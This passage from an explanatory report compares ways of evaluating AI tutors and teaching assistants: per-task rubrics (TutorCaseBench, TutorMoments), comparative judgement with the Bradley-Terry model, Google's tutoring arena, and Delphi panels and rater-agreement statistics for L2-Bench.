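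A general rubric might overlook what went wrong in the cases that every model failed. In one, a student with language difficulties takes "5 times more" to mean addition and answers 10. The recommended response, based on the case study, is to use simpler words such as "double" and "triple", but the models explained multiplication or asked why he had added the numbers. In another, a student rejects a reading task and disrupts the class. The recommended response is to replace the task with something like a crossword, but the models tried to calm the student and return to the reading. These responses would probably still earn good marks on most shared rubrics for clear explanations and a calm tone.

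However, these replies may not have been bad. A case study can show that an approach helped one student, but not that every other approach would have failed. The models also had to infer from six turns of dialogue what researchers had learned by studying the student. When the team showed the models strategies from similar cases, success on immediate replies rose by an average of 9.9 percentage points, although success on long-term plans fell by 5.2.

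Another concern is that language models wrote TutorCaseBench's criteria. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a finding that replacing model-written criteria with expert ones makes automatic graders about 27% more accurate. TutorCaseBench's criteria are at least based on documented teaching. Reviewers compared a sample of the rubrics with the original papers and judged 69% fully supported and the rest partly supported. But the 12 reviewers were university students, and they didn't assess whether the rubrics were good advice for teachers.

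### The same reply under two rules

In TutorCaseBench, one student refuses to present her work because she thinks it is wrong, and calls herself stupid. The recommended response is to check that the work is correct before she presents it. Suppose one tutor replies, "Let's check your answers together before you present." Another replies, "You're not stupid, and everyone makes mistakes. I know this feels scary, so just show us the first part." These replies and the summed rubric below are invented.

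| Criterion | Weight | First reply | Second reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the work with the student | +8 | 8 | 0 |
| Shows understanding of her feelings | +7 | 0 | 7 |
| Encourages her | +5 | 0 | 5 |
| Breaks the task into smaller parts | +6 | 0 | 6 |
| **Composite score** | | **31%** | **69%** |

The second reply wins easily. The ranking reverses if the rubric for this case lists only two approaches, checking the work with the student or asking a classmate to confirm it, and a reply needs to use just one. The first reply then succeeds and the second fails.

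This reversal requires the shorter list. If the any-one rule applied to all four criteria in the table, both replies would succeed. When both rules use the same positive criteria, they can never rank two replies to one task in opposite orders, because a reply that fails the any-one rule also earns no points.

Over several tasks, success rate and average score can rank models differently. Suppose a model succeeds on a task if it meets at least one of three equally weighted criteria. A model that meets one criterion on each of two tasks succeeds on both, with an average score of 33%. A model that meets all three on the first task and none on the second succeeds on only one, but its average score is 50%. A school would have to decide whether it prefers a tutor that is adequate on every task or one that is excellent on some and fails on others.

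On the real responses in TutorCaseBench, the choice between the two rules greatly affects the models' scores but barely changes their ranking. Claude Opus 4.7 met only 28.8% of the criteria on average, about half its success rate. Of the 11 models, only Gemma 4 31B and GPT-5.4 Mini swap places.

The any-one rule, a minimum threshold of one criterion, has its own bias because a longer list offers more ways to pass. If a response had a 30% chance of meeting each criterion independently, it would pass 51% of the time with two criteria and 76% of the time with four. The rule also subtracts nothing for faults, so a reply that checks the student's work and then embarrasses her in front of the class could still pass.

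### TutorMoments: when to help and when to hold back

TutorMoments, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), tests whether a tutor makes the right kind of move at a particular moment, instead of using a list of desirable features for each task.

Zhang and colleagues recruited 27 experienced mathematics teachers to read transcripts of real online tutoring with US students in grades 2 to 7. The teachers marked moments when the tutor should have made a problem more accessible or pushed the student to think harder. On average, 3.5 teachers described each moment in their own words. A language model turned their descriptions into labels, and the majority label became the standard. In an example from Ai2's *TutorMoments* (2026), two teachers call for harder thinking and one calls for support. The benchmark treats this as a moment for harder thinking, so a tutor who offers only support fails, although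 one of the three teachers would have approved.

The team left out ties and selected 520 moments, half of each kind. At each one, the model being tested takes over from the human tutor and writes three messages, while another model plays the student. The tested model succeeds if it makes the move the teachers wanted without doing too much of the student's thinking. The team ran each model with a plain prompt, which told it to use what it knew about great tutoring, and with a detailed prompt that explained when to help and when to hold back.

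| Tutor | Prompt | Gives support when needed | Pushes for harder thinking when appropriate | Avoids helping too much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human tutors | None | 45.8% | 18.2% | 49.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Plain | 61.5% | 20.8% | 46.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Detailed | 85.8% | 83.1% | 89.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Plain | 72.7% | 22.3% | 54.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Detailed | 89.6% | 71.2% | 85.4% |
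| GPT-5.5 | Plain | 26.9% | 4.6% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | Detailed | 77.3% | 53.1% | 66.5% |

The tutors were trained volunteers and college students, and the teachers had deliberately looked for moments when the tutoring could have gone better, so the human scores are not a standard for good teaching. The models' scores are more informative. With the plain prompt, each of the seven models in the study rarely challenged students who were ready for it, and a rubric that rewarded support on every task would not have revealed this.

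In a test on transcripts of human tutoring, the automatic grader found 90% of the cases where teachers had described support, but only 55% of those where they had described a push for harder thinking. Some of the low scores for harder thinking may therefore be underestimates.

A tutor can also do well at both kinds of moment without adapting, by giving some support and asking for an explanation every time. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by measuring how much each tutor's mix of moves differed between the two kinds of moment. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference more than doubled with the detailed prompt. For Claude Opus 4.8, it hardly changed, even though the model's score for harder thinking rose from 20.8% to 83.1%. According to the project's website, Ai2's *TutorMoments-Preview*, the method pulled these early measurements towards zero, so they are only a rough guide. But they suggest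 that the tutor with the highest score for harder thinking is not necessarily the most adaptable.

### What is lost without shared criteria

When every task has its own criteria, none of them recurs, so it is harder to find out what a model is generally good at. TutorBench partly makes up for this by tagging criteria with eight tutoring skills. Models met 53.7% of the criteria on recognising a student's correct steps but only 32.8% of those that called for examples or analogies. However, each tag covers many different criteria, and a good analogy may be much harder to find for one problem than for another.

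Expert time is also a constraint. TutorMoments needed more than 5,000 written descriptions, paid at $35 to $45 an hour, to label 1,536 moments. Even then, one teacher's change of mind could reverse a two-to-one label. TutorCaseBench relies on what a single paper reported about a student or group of students. A bad task criterion could easily stay in place because it affects only one rubric, while a badly worded consensus criterion affects many tasks, so someone is likely to notice it.

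The resulting scores are difficult to compare, even when they are nearly equal. The best model scored 55.65% in TutorBench's original results and 55.8% in TutorCaseBench's. TutorBench's figure is an average share of weighted points on tasks selected for their difficulty, while TutorCaseBench's is the share of cases in which a response used at least one recommended approach.

### Combining shared and specific criteria

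Supporters of consensus criteria reply that a rubric can include both kinds, as L2-Bench's rubrics do. *MMTutorBench* (2025), a benchmark for mathematics tutoring, combines them within a single criterion. It grades every response on the same six dimensions, but the standard can depend on the problem. One dimension is whether the response identifies the key insight for the next step, and a reference answer taken from an instructor's video gives that insight. Developers can therefore compare how often models identify the insight across many problems, even though the insight differs each time.

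A shared criterion that is wrong for the situation still distorts scores after task criteria are added. Suppose a class has already mastered the material, and activities for it are graded on two criteria. L2-Bench's shared criterion gives 6 points for early support, and a task criterion gives 8 points for starting with independent work. An activity that starts with support would score 6 out of 14, or 43%, and one that starts with independent work would score 57%. The second activity is better for this class, but it leads by much less than it should, because without the shared criterion the scores would be 0% and 100%.

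A benchmark could keep its shared criteria but apply each one only where it fits. HealthBench already does this by applying its criterion on urgent care only to emergencies. Similarly, TutorMoments checks for the same two moves at every moment, but the teachers' label determines which one earns credit. L2-Bench could label each task with how much support the learners need.

Someone would have to assign those labels, and the teachers in TutorMoments often disagreed. When more than one teacher commented on whether a moment called for support, they were unanimous 68% of the time, compared with 63% for whether it called for harder thinking. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some of the teachers were judging different points in the same exchange, which clearer instructions might fix, but they attribute the rest to real differences in professional judgement.

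## The case for comparing whole responses

Criteria contain only what their writers thought of in advance, whether they apply to many tasks or only one. Some researchers doubt that any list can adequately assess a lesson plan or a tutoring conversation. They think experienced teachers recognise good work better than they can explain it, so they would rather ask teachers which of two responses is better. The idea comes from a long debate about how to mark students' essays.

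### Sadler's objections to preset criteria

In *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, Sadler (2009) criticised the fixed lists of criteria that many universities had adopted for marking essays, designs and other work with no single right answer. He drew on conversations with academics in many disciplines.

Many markers have noticed a mismatch between a list of criteria and their own judgement. An essay they think is brilliant can get too low a total because it isn't outstanding on every criterion, while a mediocre essay can do well on all of them. Markers tend to trust their overall impression, and they often adjust the marks on separate criteria until the total agrees with it, so the student gets scores that were worked out backwards from that impression.

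Sometimes a marker can identify a quality that is crucial in a particular piece of work but isn't on the list of criteria. Sadler calls this an emergent criterion. A marker who rewards it breaks an implicit promise to students that only the published criteria count. Longer lists don't solve the problem. Rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from published lists and could have found more. He also thinks some qualities may be impossible to put into words.

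He also objects to adding up weighted scores, because the sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses and ignores how criteria affect each other. For example, clear instructions in a lesson plan are nearly worthless unless the activity is worth doing. Six criteria form 15 pairs that could interact like this, and a weighted sum accounts for none of these interactions.

L2-Bench's automatic grader judges each criterion separately, so it can't adjust its verdicts to fit an overall impression. But it also can't report that a plan is excellent, or hopeless, for a reason missing from the criteria. A human marker who bends the criteria at least reflects that reason in the score.

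Sadler suggests a test of whether a list of criteria is sufficient. The list fails if anyone can find outstanding work that does not excel on at least one criterion, or work that is strong on every criterion but not good. A benchmark's team could check for the second kind of work by asking teachers to write a response that meets every criterion but that they would never use.

His evidence is limited because he doesn't count how often each problem occurs. He also admits that traditional overall marking has serious faults. For example, markers become more lenient or more severe as they work through a pile, and they judge a middling essay harshly after several good ones. He concludes that overall judgement deserves another look, but in a better form.

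### Comparing instead of marking

Comparative judgement is one candidate method for comparing whole responses. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed it as a way to measure properties that have no physical unit, such as the quality of handwriting. People pick the better of two samples at a time, and a statistical model turns their choices into a scale.

Pollitt (2004), in *Let's stop marking exams*, proposed using this method for school examinations. Examiners make many small judgements and add up the points, but Pollitt saw no reason why the total should match the overall judgement an exam is supposed to provide. He wanted to ask examiners for that judgement directly. Grades would not work well for this, because a marker who calls an essay a B is comparing it with other essays from memory, and each marker remembers different ones. It would be better to have the same judge compare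 two essays side by side. English exam boards had already used such comparisons for about a decade to check whether different exams were equally demanding.

Pollitt (2012), in *Comparative judgement for assessment*, says that marking is little more than two centuries old and assumes that earlier examiners judged work as a whole. But according to *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement* (2022), supporters of comparative judgement treat the psychology behind it superficially.

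### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual way to turn choices into a scale is the Bradley-Terry model. Education researchers often treat it as a version of the Rasch model used in testing, as *Comparative judgement in undergraduate mathematics* (2021) explains. Each response has a quality value, and the chance that it wins depends only on the difference between its value and its opponent's:

probability that A beats B = e^(a − b) ÷ (1 + e^(a − b))

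Here a and b are the two quality values and e is about 2.718. Suppose lesson plan A has a quality of 1.5 and plan B has 0.5. The difference is 1, so the probability is 2.718 ÷ 3.718, or 73%. The probability would be 50% if the plans were equally good and 88% if the difference were 2.

Software estimates the quality values by starting with a guess, using the formula to predict how many comparisons each response should have won, and adjusting the values until the predictions match the actual wins. A win against a strong response therefore raises a response's value more than a win against a weak one.

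Judges don't have to compare every pair. In *Using Adaptive Comparative Judgement to Obtain a Highly Reliable Rank Order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays on flood management. They compared about 2% of the 158,766 possible pairs, and the reported reliability was 0.97 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The new ranking had a correlation of only 0.63 with the essays' original marks. Those marks were probably not very consistent, since two markers of a similar question had reached a correlation of only 0.59. The judges may also have used a criterion that wasn't in the mark scheme. Several of their comments mentioned the strength of a student's argument, but the words "argue" and "argument" appear nowhere in the scheme. Strength of argument looks like one of Sadler's emergent criteria.

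The reliability of 0.97 is probably too high. The adaptive software paired essays that had similar results so far, to avoid wasting time on obvious choices. Bramley and Wheadon (2015), in *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a reliability above 0.8 even when the choices are random. A likely reason is that an essay that wins its first few comparisons by luck is then paired with other lucky winners, so it can stay near the top by winning only half of its later comparisons.

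### When a judge's severity cancels out

Supporters often argue that comparison removes the effect of rater severity, and the formula shows why. If a severe judge sees every response as one point worse, the difference between two responses stays the same, since (a − 1) − (b − 1) = a − b. The two raters who marked five lesson plans one point apart would choose the same plan in all ten possible pairs.

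The argument fails when a judge is severe about only some responses. Suppose plan A opens with a song, and one judge dislikes songs in class so much that she rates its quality 2 points lower. She sees plan A as −0.5 and plan B as 0.5, so she prefers plan B 73% of the time, while her colleagues prefer plan A just as often. Whitehouse and Pollitt accept that individual biases cancel out only if the judges share a set of criteria. Their software flagged four of the 23 judges as out of line with the rest, and judges who taught only younger students were less consistent on average. But this kind of check finds only judges who differ from their colleagues, and Pollitt concedes that the analysis can't detect a bias that every judge shares.

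There are also ways to deal with severity other than comparison. Benton and Gallacher (2018), in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, used 150 English essays by 16-year-olds. One group of examiners had compared the essays in pairs, and 17 others had each marked every essay conventionally. Benton and Gallacher then rebuilt the comparisons from the marks, so if a marker had given essay 131 a higher mark than essay 20, that counted as a win for essay 131. They judged each method by how well its scores matched the same students' other results in English.

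| Method | Examiner time per essay | Correlation with English Language coursework | Correlation with English Literature results |
|---|---|---|---|
| One mark | 7 minutes | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| One mark, adjusted for the marker's habits | 7 minutes | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Average of two adjusted marks | 14 minutes | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| Real comparisons, paired at random | 23.5 minutes | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Comparisons rebuilt from marks | 93.8 minutes | 0.56 | 0.65 |

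The adjustment subtracts each marker's average and accounts for the spread of their marks. Real comparisons did better than a single mark, but this adjustment closed between a third and a half of the gap. The rebuilt comparisons did about as well as the real ones, although no marker had compared essays side by side to produce them. The benefit therefore seems to come from having about 13 judgements of each essay and a good statistical model. Two adjusted marks did at least as well as real comparisons and took less time.

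This was one study of one kind of essay, and the marking time is a rough estimate from the examiners' own reports. The reliability figures it used also support the earlier warning. Adaptive pairing of these essays had a reported reliability of 0.97, compared with 0.72 for random pairing, but its scores matched the students' other results less well. For anyone grading AI responses, rater severity alone is a weak reason to give up criteria, because a team can adjust for it as long as each rater sees a similar mix of responses.

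### Google's arena for learning

In May 2025, Google's LearnLM Team applied comparative judgement to AI tutors in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning*. The team tested five models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and OpenAI's o3, GPT-4o and ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app.

The best-known public arena, Chatbot Arena, sends the same message to two models at every turn. That doesn't suit tutoring, because a good tutor steers the conversation, and a student would reply differently to each model. Google's arena let each conversation take its own course. A pool of 189 educators and teaching experts played the student, talking first to one model and then to another without knowing which models they were.

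The conversations followed 49 scenarios based on suggestions from teachers and education organisations. Each scenario gave the student's personality, learning goal and first message, along with a plan for the conversation and any study material. One educator had to play a 12-year-old. This stage produced 1,333 pairs of conversations.

Playing a reluctant student while assessing the tutor is difficult, so the team had a pool of 206 educators and experts review the transcripts afterwards. About three reviewers independently assessed each pair. They first rated each conversation on 25 statements, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and could mark a statement as not applicable. The statements covered five principles:

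- managing the amount of information the student has to handle
- encouraging active learning
- helping students to reflect on their own thinking
- stimulating curiosity
- adapting to the student

The reviewers then chose which tutor had taught better and which had done more to help the student reach the learning goal. The team used the Bradley-Terry model to turn these choices into rankings.

Gemini came first for tutoring, followed by ChatGPT-4o. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 tied for third, and GPT-4o came last. The table shows how often reviewers preferred Gemini's tutoring when they didn't call a tie, and the quality difference each percentage implies under the formula.

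| Gemini's opponent | Gemini preferred | Implied difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 61.0% | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 0.91 |
| o3 | 74.2% | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 81.8% | 1.50 |

Leaving out ties makes these leads look larger. If reviewers had called a tie in a fifth of the comparisons with ChatGPT-4o, they would have preferred Gemini in only 49% of all those comparisons.

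Gemini also had the highest ratings on all five principles, between 82% and 84% of the maximum. All five models are now out of date, so the results matter mainly as a demonstration of the method. Google ran the contest that its own model won, although hiding the models' names gave some protection against bias.

The ranking of the other four models is less certain than Gemini's first place. On average, 6.8 educators tried each match-up in each scenario. Multiplying that by 49 scenarios and Gemini's four opponents gives 1,333, the number of pairs reported, so Gemini apparently took part in every one. If so, nobody compared ChatGPT-4o with GPT-4o directly. They are about 1.05 apart in the table, which implies that ChatGPT-4o would win 74% of the time, but only if a single scale of quality fits all the models.

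### Students and reviewers disagreed

When asked which conversation had better helped them reach their learning goal, the educators who played students ranked Gemini and ChatGPT-4o equal first. The reviewers, reading the same conversations, clearly preferred Gemini. The LearnLM Team suggests that students like immediate help even when it isn't good teaching. After talking to ChatGPT-4o, one educator wrote, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it was bad tutoring.

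Slow replies may be another reason. In the comments, several role-players complained about long delays from Gemini, and one reported waiting ten minutes for a reply. The reviewers read finished transcripts, so they wouldn't have noticed the delays. A slow tutor is worse for a real student, but the delay may have come from the experimental servers that Google used for Gemini, in which case it is little evidence of how well the model teaches.

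A preference therefore depends on who is choosing and what they can see. The reviewers had also just rated both tutors on 25 statements, including whether the tutor avoided giving away answers too quickly, so their choices were not the pure overall judgements that Sadler and Pollitt had in mind. Rating the statements may have influenced what the reviewers valued.

### What a preference leaves out

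Google presumably included the statements because a preference doesn't tell a developer what to fix. If a teacher prefers one lesson plan to another, the losing plan might have unrealistic timings, dull activities or nothing wrong with it. Another tool for comparing tutors, *AITutor-EvalKit* (2025), shows two tutors' replies side by side and lets the user choose the better one or call them equally good or bad, but it also displays automatic scores on up to four aspects of teaching. Written comments can also show what to fix. In Google's arena, they revealed that several models gave answers away and let students wander off the subject.

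Judges might also choose the longer or more polished response. Benton and Gallacher found no sign of this for length. Very short essays did badly under both methods, very long ones gained nothing extra, and the link between length and score was no stronger for comparisons than for the principal examiner's marks. However, the judges were experienced markers of that exam. The same article mentions an earlier study of speaking tests in which candidates' personalities and physical attractiveness influenced the judges. In Google's arena, long replies often counted against a tutor, and some educators found emojis friendly while others found them distracting.

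A more basic limitation is that the formula uses only the differences between responses, so if every response became one point worse, every probability would stay the same. The subtraction that removes a judge's severity also removes any fixed standard, and a tutor can win most of its comparisons and still be unfit for a classroom. Pollitt proposed including some scripts from earlier exams whose standard was already known. An AI benchmark could similarly include lesson plans that teachers have already judged to be just good enough. L2-Bench's team also collected preferences between reference answers and AI responses, although a reference answer is meant to be better than that.

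More comparisons are also needed as models become more similar. A model that wins 73% of the time can be distinguished from chance after about 20 independent comparisons, but one that wins 55% of the time needs nearly 400. Comparing two models that close on each of L2-Bench's 12 competencies would take more than 4,600 comparisons, or almost 400 hours of expert time at five minutes each. Judgments are also less reliable when responses are similar in quality. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation* (2026), people judged pairs of tutor replies more consistently when the replies clearly differed in quality.

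Language models can make comparisons much more cheaply than people can. In *Facial-Expression-Aware Prompting for Empathetic LLM Tutoring* (2026), people ranked replies from four versions of a tutor on a selection of turns, while GPT-5.1 compared versions on every turn of every conversation. The model judged each pair twice, once in each order, because automatic graders may favour whichever reply comes first.

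There is some evidence that language models, like people, do better with relative judgements. In *IDEAlign*, Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) gave experienced teachers three sets of feedback on the same student essay and asked which set's recommended changes differed most from the others. Models agreed with the teachers more closely when given the same task than when asked to score the similarity of each pair. They still agreed with the teachers less than the teachers agreed with one another, and Nam and colleagues recommend using models to reduce experts' workload, but not to replace experts. The task was also about similarity, and deciding which feedback would help the student more may be harder.

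## Whether practitioners agree on what a good response contains

People who write consensus criteria have to state what they are looking for in a response, which judges who compare whole responses never have to do. Other practitioners then have to accept those criteria. If half of all experienced teachers would remove a criterion, a model that loses points on it has only failed to meet the other half's idea of good teaching.

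Practitioners who share a criterion can still disagree about which responses meet it. They can also disagree about the criterion itself, as when two teachers both see that a plan never presents any grammar but only one thinks it should.

### Delphi panels and the content validity ratio

In a Delphi study, experts separately rate a list of statements, usually without knowing who else is on the panel. The organisers send everyone a summary of the group's ratings, and the experts rate the statements again. They can change their minds without a senior colleague there to sway them. The organisers should decide in advance when to stop and what will count as agreement. Otherwise they can add rounds until the ratings converge, or choose a rule that the results already satisfy.

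A quicker method needs only one round. In 1975 the psychologist Charles Lawshe proposed asking each expert whether an item is essential, useful but not essential, or unnecessary. The content validity ratio compares the number who say "essential" with half the panel:

content validity ratio = (n − N/2) ÷ (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and n is the number who call the item essential. If 16 of 20 experts call it essential, the ratio is (16 − 10) ÷ 10, or 0.6. The ratio is 1 if all of them do, 0 if exactly half do and −1 if none do.

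Four experts out of five give the same ratio as 16 out of 20, 0.6, but are much weaker evidence. If the experts decided by tossing coins, at least four out of five would say "essential" 19% of the time, and at least 16 out of 20 only 0.6% of the time. Lawshe therefore set a higher minimum ratio for small panels. Even so, doing better than chance is a low standard for criteria like "gives clear instructions", which few teachers would reject once they saw them on a list.

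### How a divided profession can appear to agree

The choice of panel can produce consensus by itself. Suppose 55% of language teachers would call a criterion essential. A random panel of 20 would give it about 11 votes, for a ratio of 0.1. If a publisher instead recruited the 20 through an association where 80% of members held that view, the criterion would get about 16 votes and a ratio of 0.6, which would overstate its support among language teachers as a whole.

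Whether a criterion passes also depends on the threshold. A criterion with 13 votes out of 20 passes under a simple majority rule but fails under a 70% rule.

### A Delphi study of values for educational AI

Autenrieth (2026), in *How AI Systems Think About Education*, used a three-round Delphi study to find out which principles experts want AI systems to follow when they teach. Ten experts from fields such as educational science, computer science and inclusion research produced 48 principles in a half-day workshop. A panel of 23 then rated the importance of each principle from 1 to 9. Autenrieth chose the panel members for their variety of views, although members could also nominate others.

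Under a rule fixed in advance, the experts counted as agreeing on a principle if at least 70% of them rated it 8 or 9 and the interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the ratings) was no more than 1 point. By the end of the second round, 29 of the 48 principles had met both conditions.

| Area | Principles | Agreed by round two |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding and building knowledge | 7 | 7 |
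| Future competencies | 6 | 5 |
| Worldview and values | 4 | 3 |
| Learning goals | 7 | 5 |
| Democratic values | 11 | 6 |
| Pedagogical attitudes | 6 | 3 |
| Aesthetic and emotional aspects | 4 | 0 |
| Preparing for advanced AI | 3 | 0 |

The seven principles in the first row include critical thinking, creativity and tolerance of errors. These are easy to support because they are so broad. Two teachers who both value critical thinking may still disagree about whether a tutor should give a stuck student a hint, and a benchmark needs criteria that specific.

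The four principles on aesthetic and emotional aspects all failed, but by different margins. Only 10 of the 23 experts gave 8 or 9 to helping learners become absorbed in a task, and the interquartile range was 4 points. By contrast, 15 gave 8 or 9 to acknowledging sensory perceptions, two short of the 17 needed, and at least half of the 23 gave it the maximum of 9. If the threshold had been 65% and the permitted interquartile range 2 points, this principle would have passed and the other three would still have failed.

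The rule also measures support more than agreement. If all 23 experts had rated a principle 2, Autenrieth would have had to record it as dissent.

Only 17 of the 23 experts took part in the third round, in which two more principles passed. The interquartile range for one of them, diversity as a resource, fell from 1.5 to 0. The reason for the change is unclear, because Autenrieth had reworded the disputed principles and added examples, the experts had seen the group's ratings, and six of them had dropped out. Dropouts alone can raise agreement substantially. If 15 of 23 experts support a principle and six of the other eight leave, support rises from 65% to 88%. There is no sign that this happened here. The experts also don't seem to have felt much pressure from the group's ratings, since 88% of individual ratings stayed the same between rounds.

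The third round also showed what the experts disagreed about. When asked how an AI system should respond to a learner under stress, one of the 17 experts preferred that it give emotional support directly, eight preferred that it recognise the stress and refer the learner to a person, and eight thought both approaches were important, depending on the context. So 16 of the 17 accepted referral in at least some situations. A criterion about referral might well win agreement, even though the vaguer principle of attending to emotional well-being did not.

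Autenrieth then had GPT-5.1 choose between pairs of teaching scenarios 102,960 times. Its choices were highly consistent, even on questions that divided the experts, where they favoured emotional responsiveness. When a benchmark's criteria begin as a model's draft, as L2-Bench's task criteria do, the draft may therefore take one side of a disputed question without showing that experts disagree. L2-Bench's experts review the drafts, but they could correct this only if they noticed it.

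### Teachers who started with a blank page

Experts on a Delphi panel mostly respond to an existing list of criteria, but in *Practitioner Voices Summit*, Demszky, Mah and Higgins (2026) asked teachers to write their own. In June 2025, 61 mathematics educators from 22 US states met for two days. They tried ChatGPT on a teaching problem, discussed what made its help good or bad, and then wrote personal rubrics for judging AI tools. The rubrics of 55 teachers contained 211 criteria, which the researchers sorted into 18 topics.

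No topic appeared in even half of the 55 rubrics. Trustworthiness and transparency came closest, with 27, followed by accuracy and accessibility with 26 each. Twenty teachers wanted the tool to save effort, 20 wanted it to make students do the difficult thinking themselves, and only one mentioned privacy.

By a rough estimate from the published counts, the teachers agreed on what to include in their rubrics only slightly more than chance would predict. Each teacher covered 5.4 topics on average. Two teachers picked at random shared about 1.9 topics, compared with about 1.6 if they had all chosen their topics at random.

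Teachers who left out a topic did not necessarily think it unimportant. Most of the 55 would surely have called accuracy important if asked. The teachers had ten minutes for a first draft and wrote no more than six criteria each. They also had different teaching scenarios in mind, because the organisers had deliberately left the context open. Demszky and colleagues suspect that privacy appeared only once because teachers assumed their school district had already checked it.

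Asking practitioners to list criteria from scratch tends to understate their agreement, because people forget things they care about. Giving them a finished list to review tends to overstate it, since people also approve of sensible suggestions they would never have made themselves.

Some of the teachers' criteria also conflict. A tool that adapts to every student may treat students unequally, and one with many options takes longer to use. Almost all the teachers wanted an assistant that carries out their plans. Only six of the 211 criteria called for a coach that would improve their teaching, for example by objecting when a teacher asks for something unwise. Research on professional learning gives a good reason for a benchmark to reward models that question a teacher's plan, but few of these teachers asked for that.

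### L2-Bench's pilot

L2-Bench gave its raters a finished list of criteria for each task. In a pilot, 39 postgraduates at a UK university, only eight of whom had taught before, worked in eight teams to rate 325 tasks. They gave each task they rated two scores from 1 to 5, one for whether it was an authentic situation in language education and one for whether its criteria were good enough to distinguish good responses from poor ones (criteria adequacy). The teams gave 1,128 ratings, 43% of the number possible, and some teams rated far more tasks than others.

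Authenticity averaged 4.24 and adequacy 3.93, so the students broadly approved of both the tasks and the criteria. But Krippendorff's alpha for adequacy was −0.01, meaning that two ratings of the same task differed about as much as two ratings picked at random from the whole study. Agreement was poor in all twelve competencies, with alpha highest for course planning, at 0.10, and below zero in eight.

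Cronbach's alpha, however, was 0.95, which normally indicates excellent internal consistency. Edgell and colleagues concluded that the tasks measured the same underlying concept but that the student raters applied "systematically different standards" to it. They attributed the difference mainly to calibration, since the students were not experienced practitioners.

They also point out that most ratings were 4 or 5, and Krippendorff's alpha tends to be low when ratings vary so little between tasks. This is a fair defence of the criteria, because uniformly good rubrics would produce this kind of low agreement. But it doesn't support the idea of a shared concept, because if the tasks barely differed, we can't tell from the ratings whether the students would have agreed on which were better.

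### Does the pilot show a shared concept?

The case for a shared concept relies on Cronbach's alpha, which depends on what counts as an item. The pilot treated the tasks as items and the raters as respondents, so alpha is high when raters who are generous on one task are also generous on the others. The following ratings are invented.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
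| Rater A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rater C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Cronbach's alpha is 1, because each rater's severity never changes, while Krippendorff's alpha, in the version for numerical marks, is −0.38. None of the three raters distinguishes between the tasks, so their marks give no evidence that they share an idea of what makes criteria good. Constant differences in severity alone can produce the pilot's pattern of high internal consistency and no agreement.

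The large number of tasks also raised alpha. The calculation included about 250 tasks, each with at least three ratings. With that many, an average correlation of only about 0.07 between tasks is enough for an alpha of 0.95. Alpha was lower within single competencies, which have far fewer tasks. The second-highest value was 0.76, for giving feedback. The team also filled in missing ratings with averages and acknowledges that this may have inflated the result.

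The students probably applied different standards, but the pilot offers little evidence that they applied them to the same concept. A better test would be to subtract each rater's average from their ratings and measure agreement again. If raters share a concept and differ only in severity, agreement should rise sharply. It would become perfect for two raters if one always scores lesson plans one point higher than the other. For the three raters in the table, every adjusted rating would be zero.

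### The main study

In March 2026, 221 practitioners in 45 countries gave 1,447 ratings of 474 tasks, about three per task. They were much better qualified than the students, and 86% reported at least ten years of experience in education. The average ratings were 4.42 for authenticity and 4.18 for adequacy, and both exceeded the team's targets overall and in all twelve competencies.

The target for adequacy was only 3.5, below the 3.93 the students had already given, so missing it would have been surprising. The rise from 3.93 to 4.18 is encouraging, but the team changed both the benchmark and the raters, so it is hard to tell how much the criteria improved.

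The practitioners' adequacy ratings also varied less than those in the pilot, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 compared with 0.99. Together with the high average, this is reasonable evidence that most practitioners who took part thought the criteria were good.

It is less clear whether the practitioners agreed on which criteria were better. Cronbach's alpha was 0.53 for authenticity and 0.61 for adequacy. Edgell and colleagues call these values moderate, but on their own scale 0.53 is poor and 0.61 is questionable. Both are also below the 0.70 target they set after the pilot. They say that Krippendorff's alpha "did not show strong agreement" but don't give its value for these ratings. The 0.362 they report is for pass/fail verdicts on responses.

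They defend using Cronbach's alpha by saying that constant differences between raters don't affect it. That is true when the raters are the items, but in the pilot's method the tasks are the items, so these differences raise alpha.

Their other evidence comes from a statistical model of each rating:

rating = overall average + rater's severity + remainder

Rater severity accounted for 27% of the variance in authenticity ratings and 33% in adequacy ratings, which is good evidence that some practitioners consistently marked harder than others. Edgell and colleagues also treat the remaining 67% to 73% as evidence that the practitioners were tracking a shared signal of quality. But the model has no term for the task, so the remainder combines real differences between tasks with random error. Random ratings with the same differences in severity could have left just as large a remainder.

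A model with a separate term for each task could divide the remainder into what raters share and what they don't. Three ratings per task would give only a rough estimate, but even that would be more informative than the present model. Edgell and colleagues also suggest in their discussion that L2-Bench's raters agreed strongly on relative rankings, but neither the severity model nor Cronbach's alpha measures that.

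### Who was on the panel

Of the 221 practitioners, 113 came from an in-house panel of teachers, 73 from outside networks and 35 from the publisher's own staff. More than half lived in five European countries. Edgell and colleagues describe all their recruitment channels as closed networks, but *AI in L2 Education Research Call for Participants* (Green, 2026) shows that the publisher also advertised on a linguistics mailing list. The notice invited educators to spend about an hour helping to "shape the future" of AI evaluation. Teachers who think a lesson plan can't be scored with a list of criteria were probably less likely to sign up.

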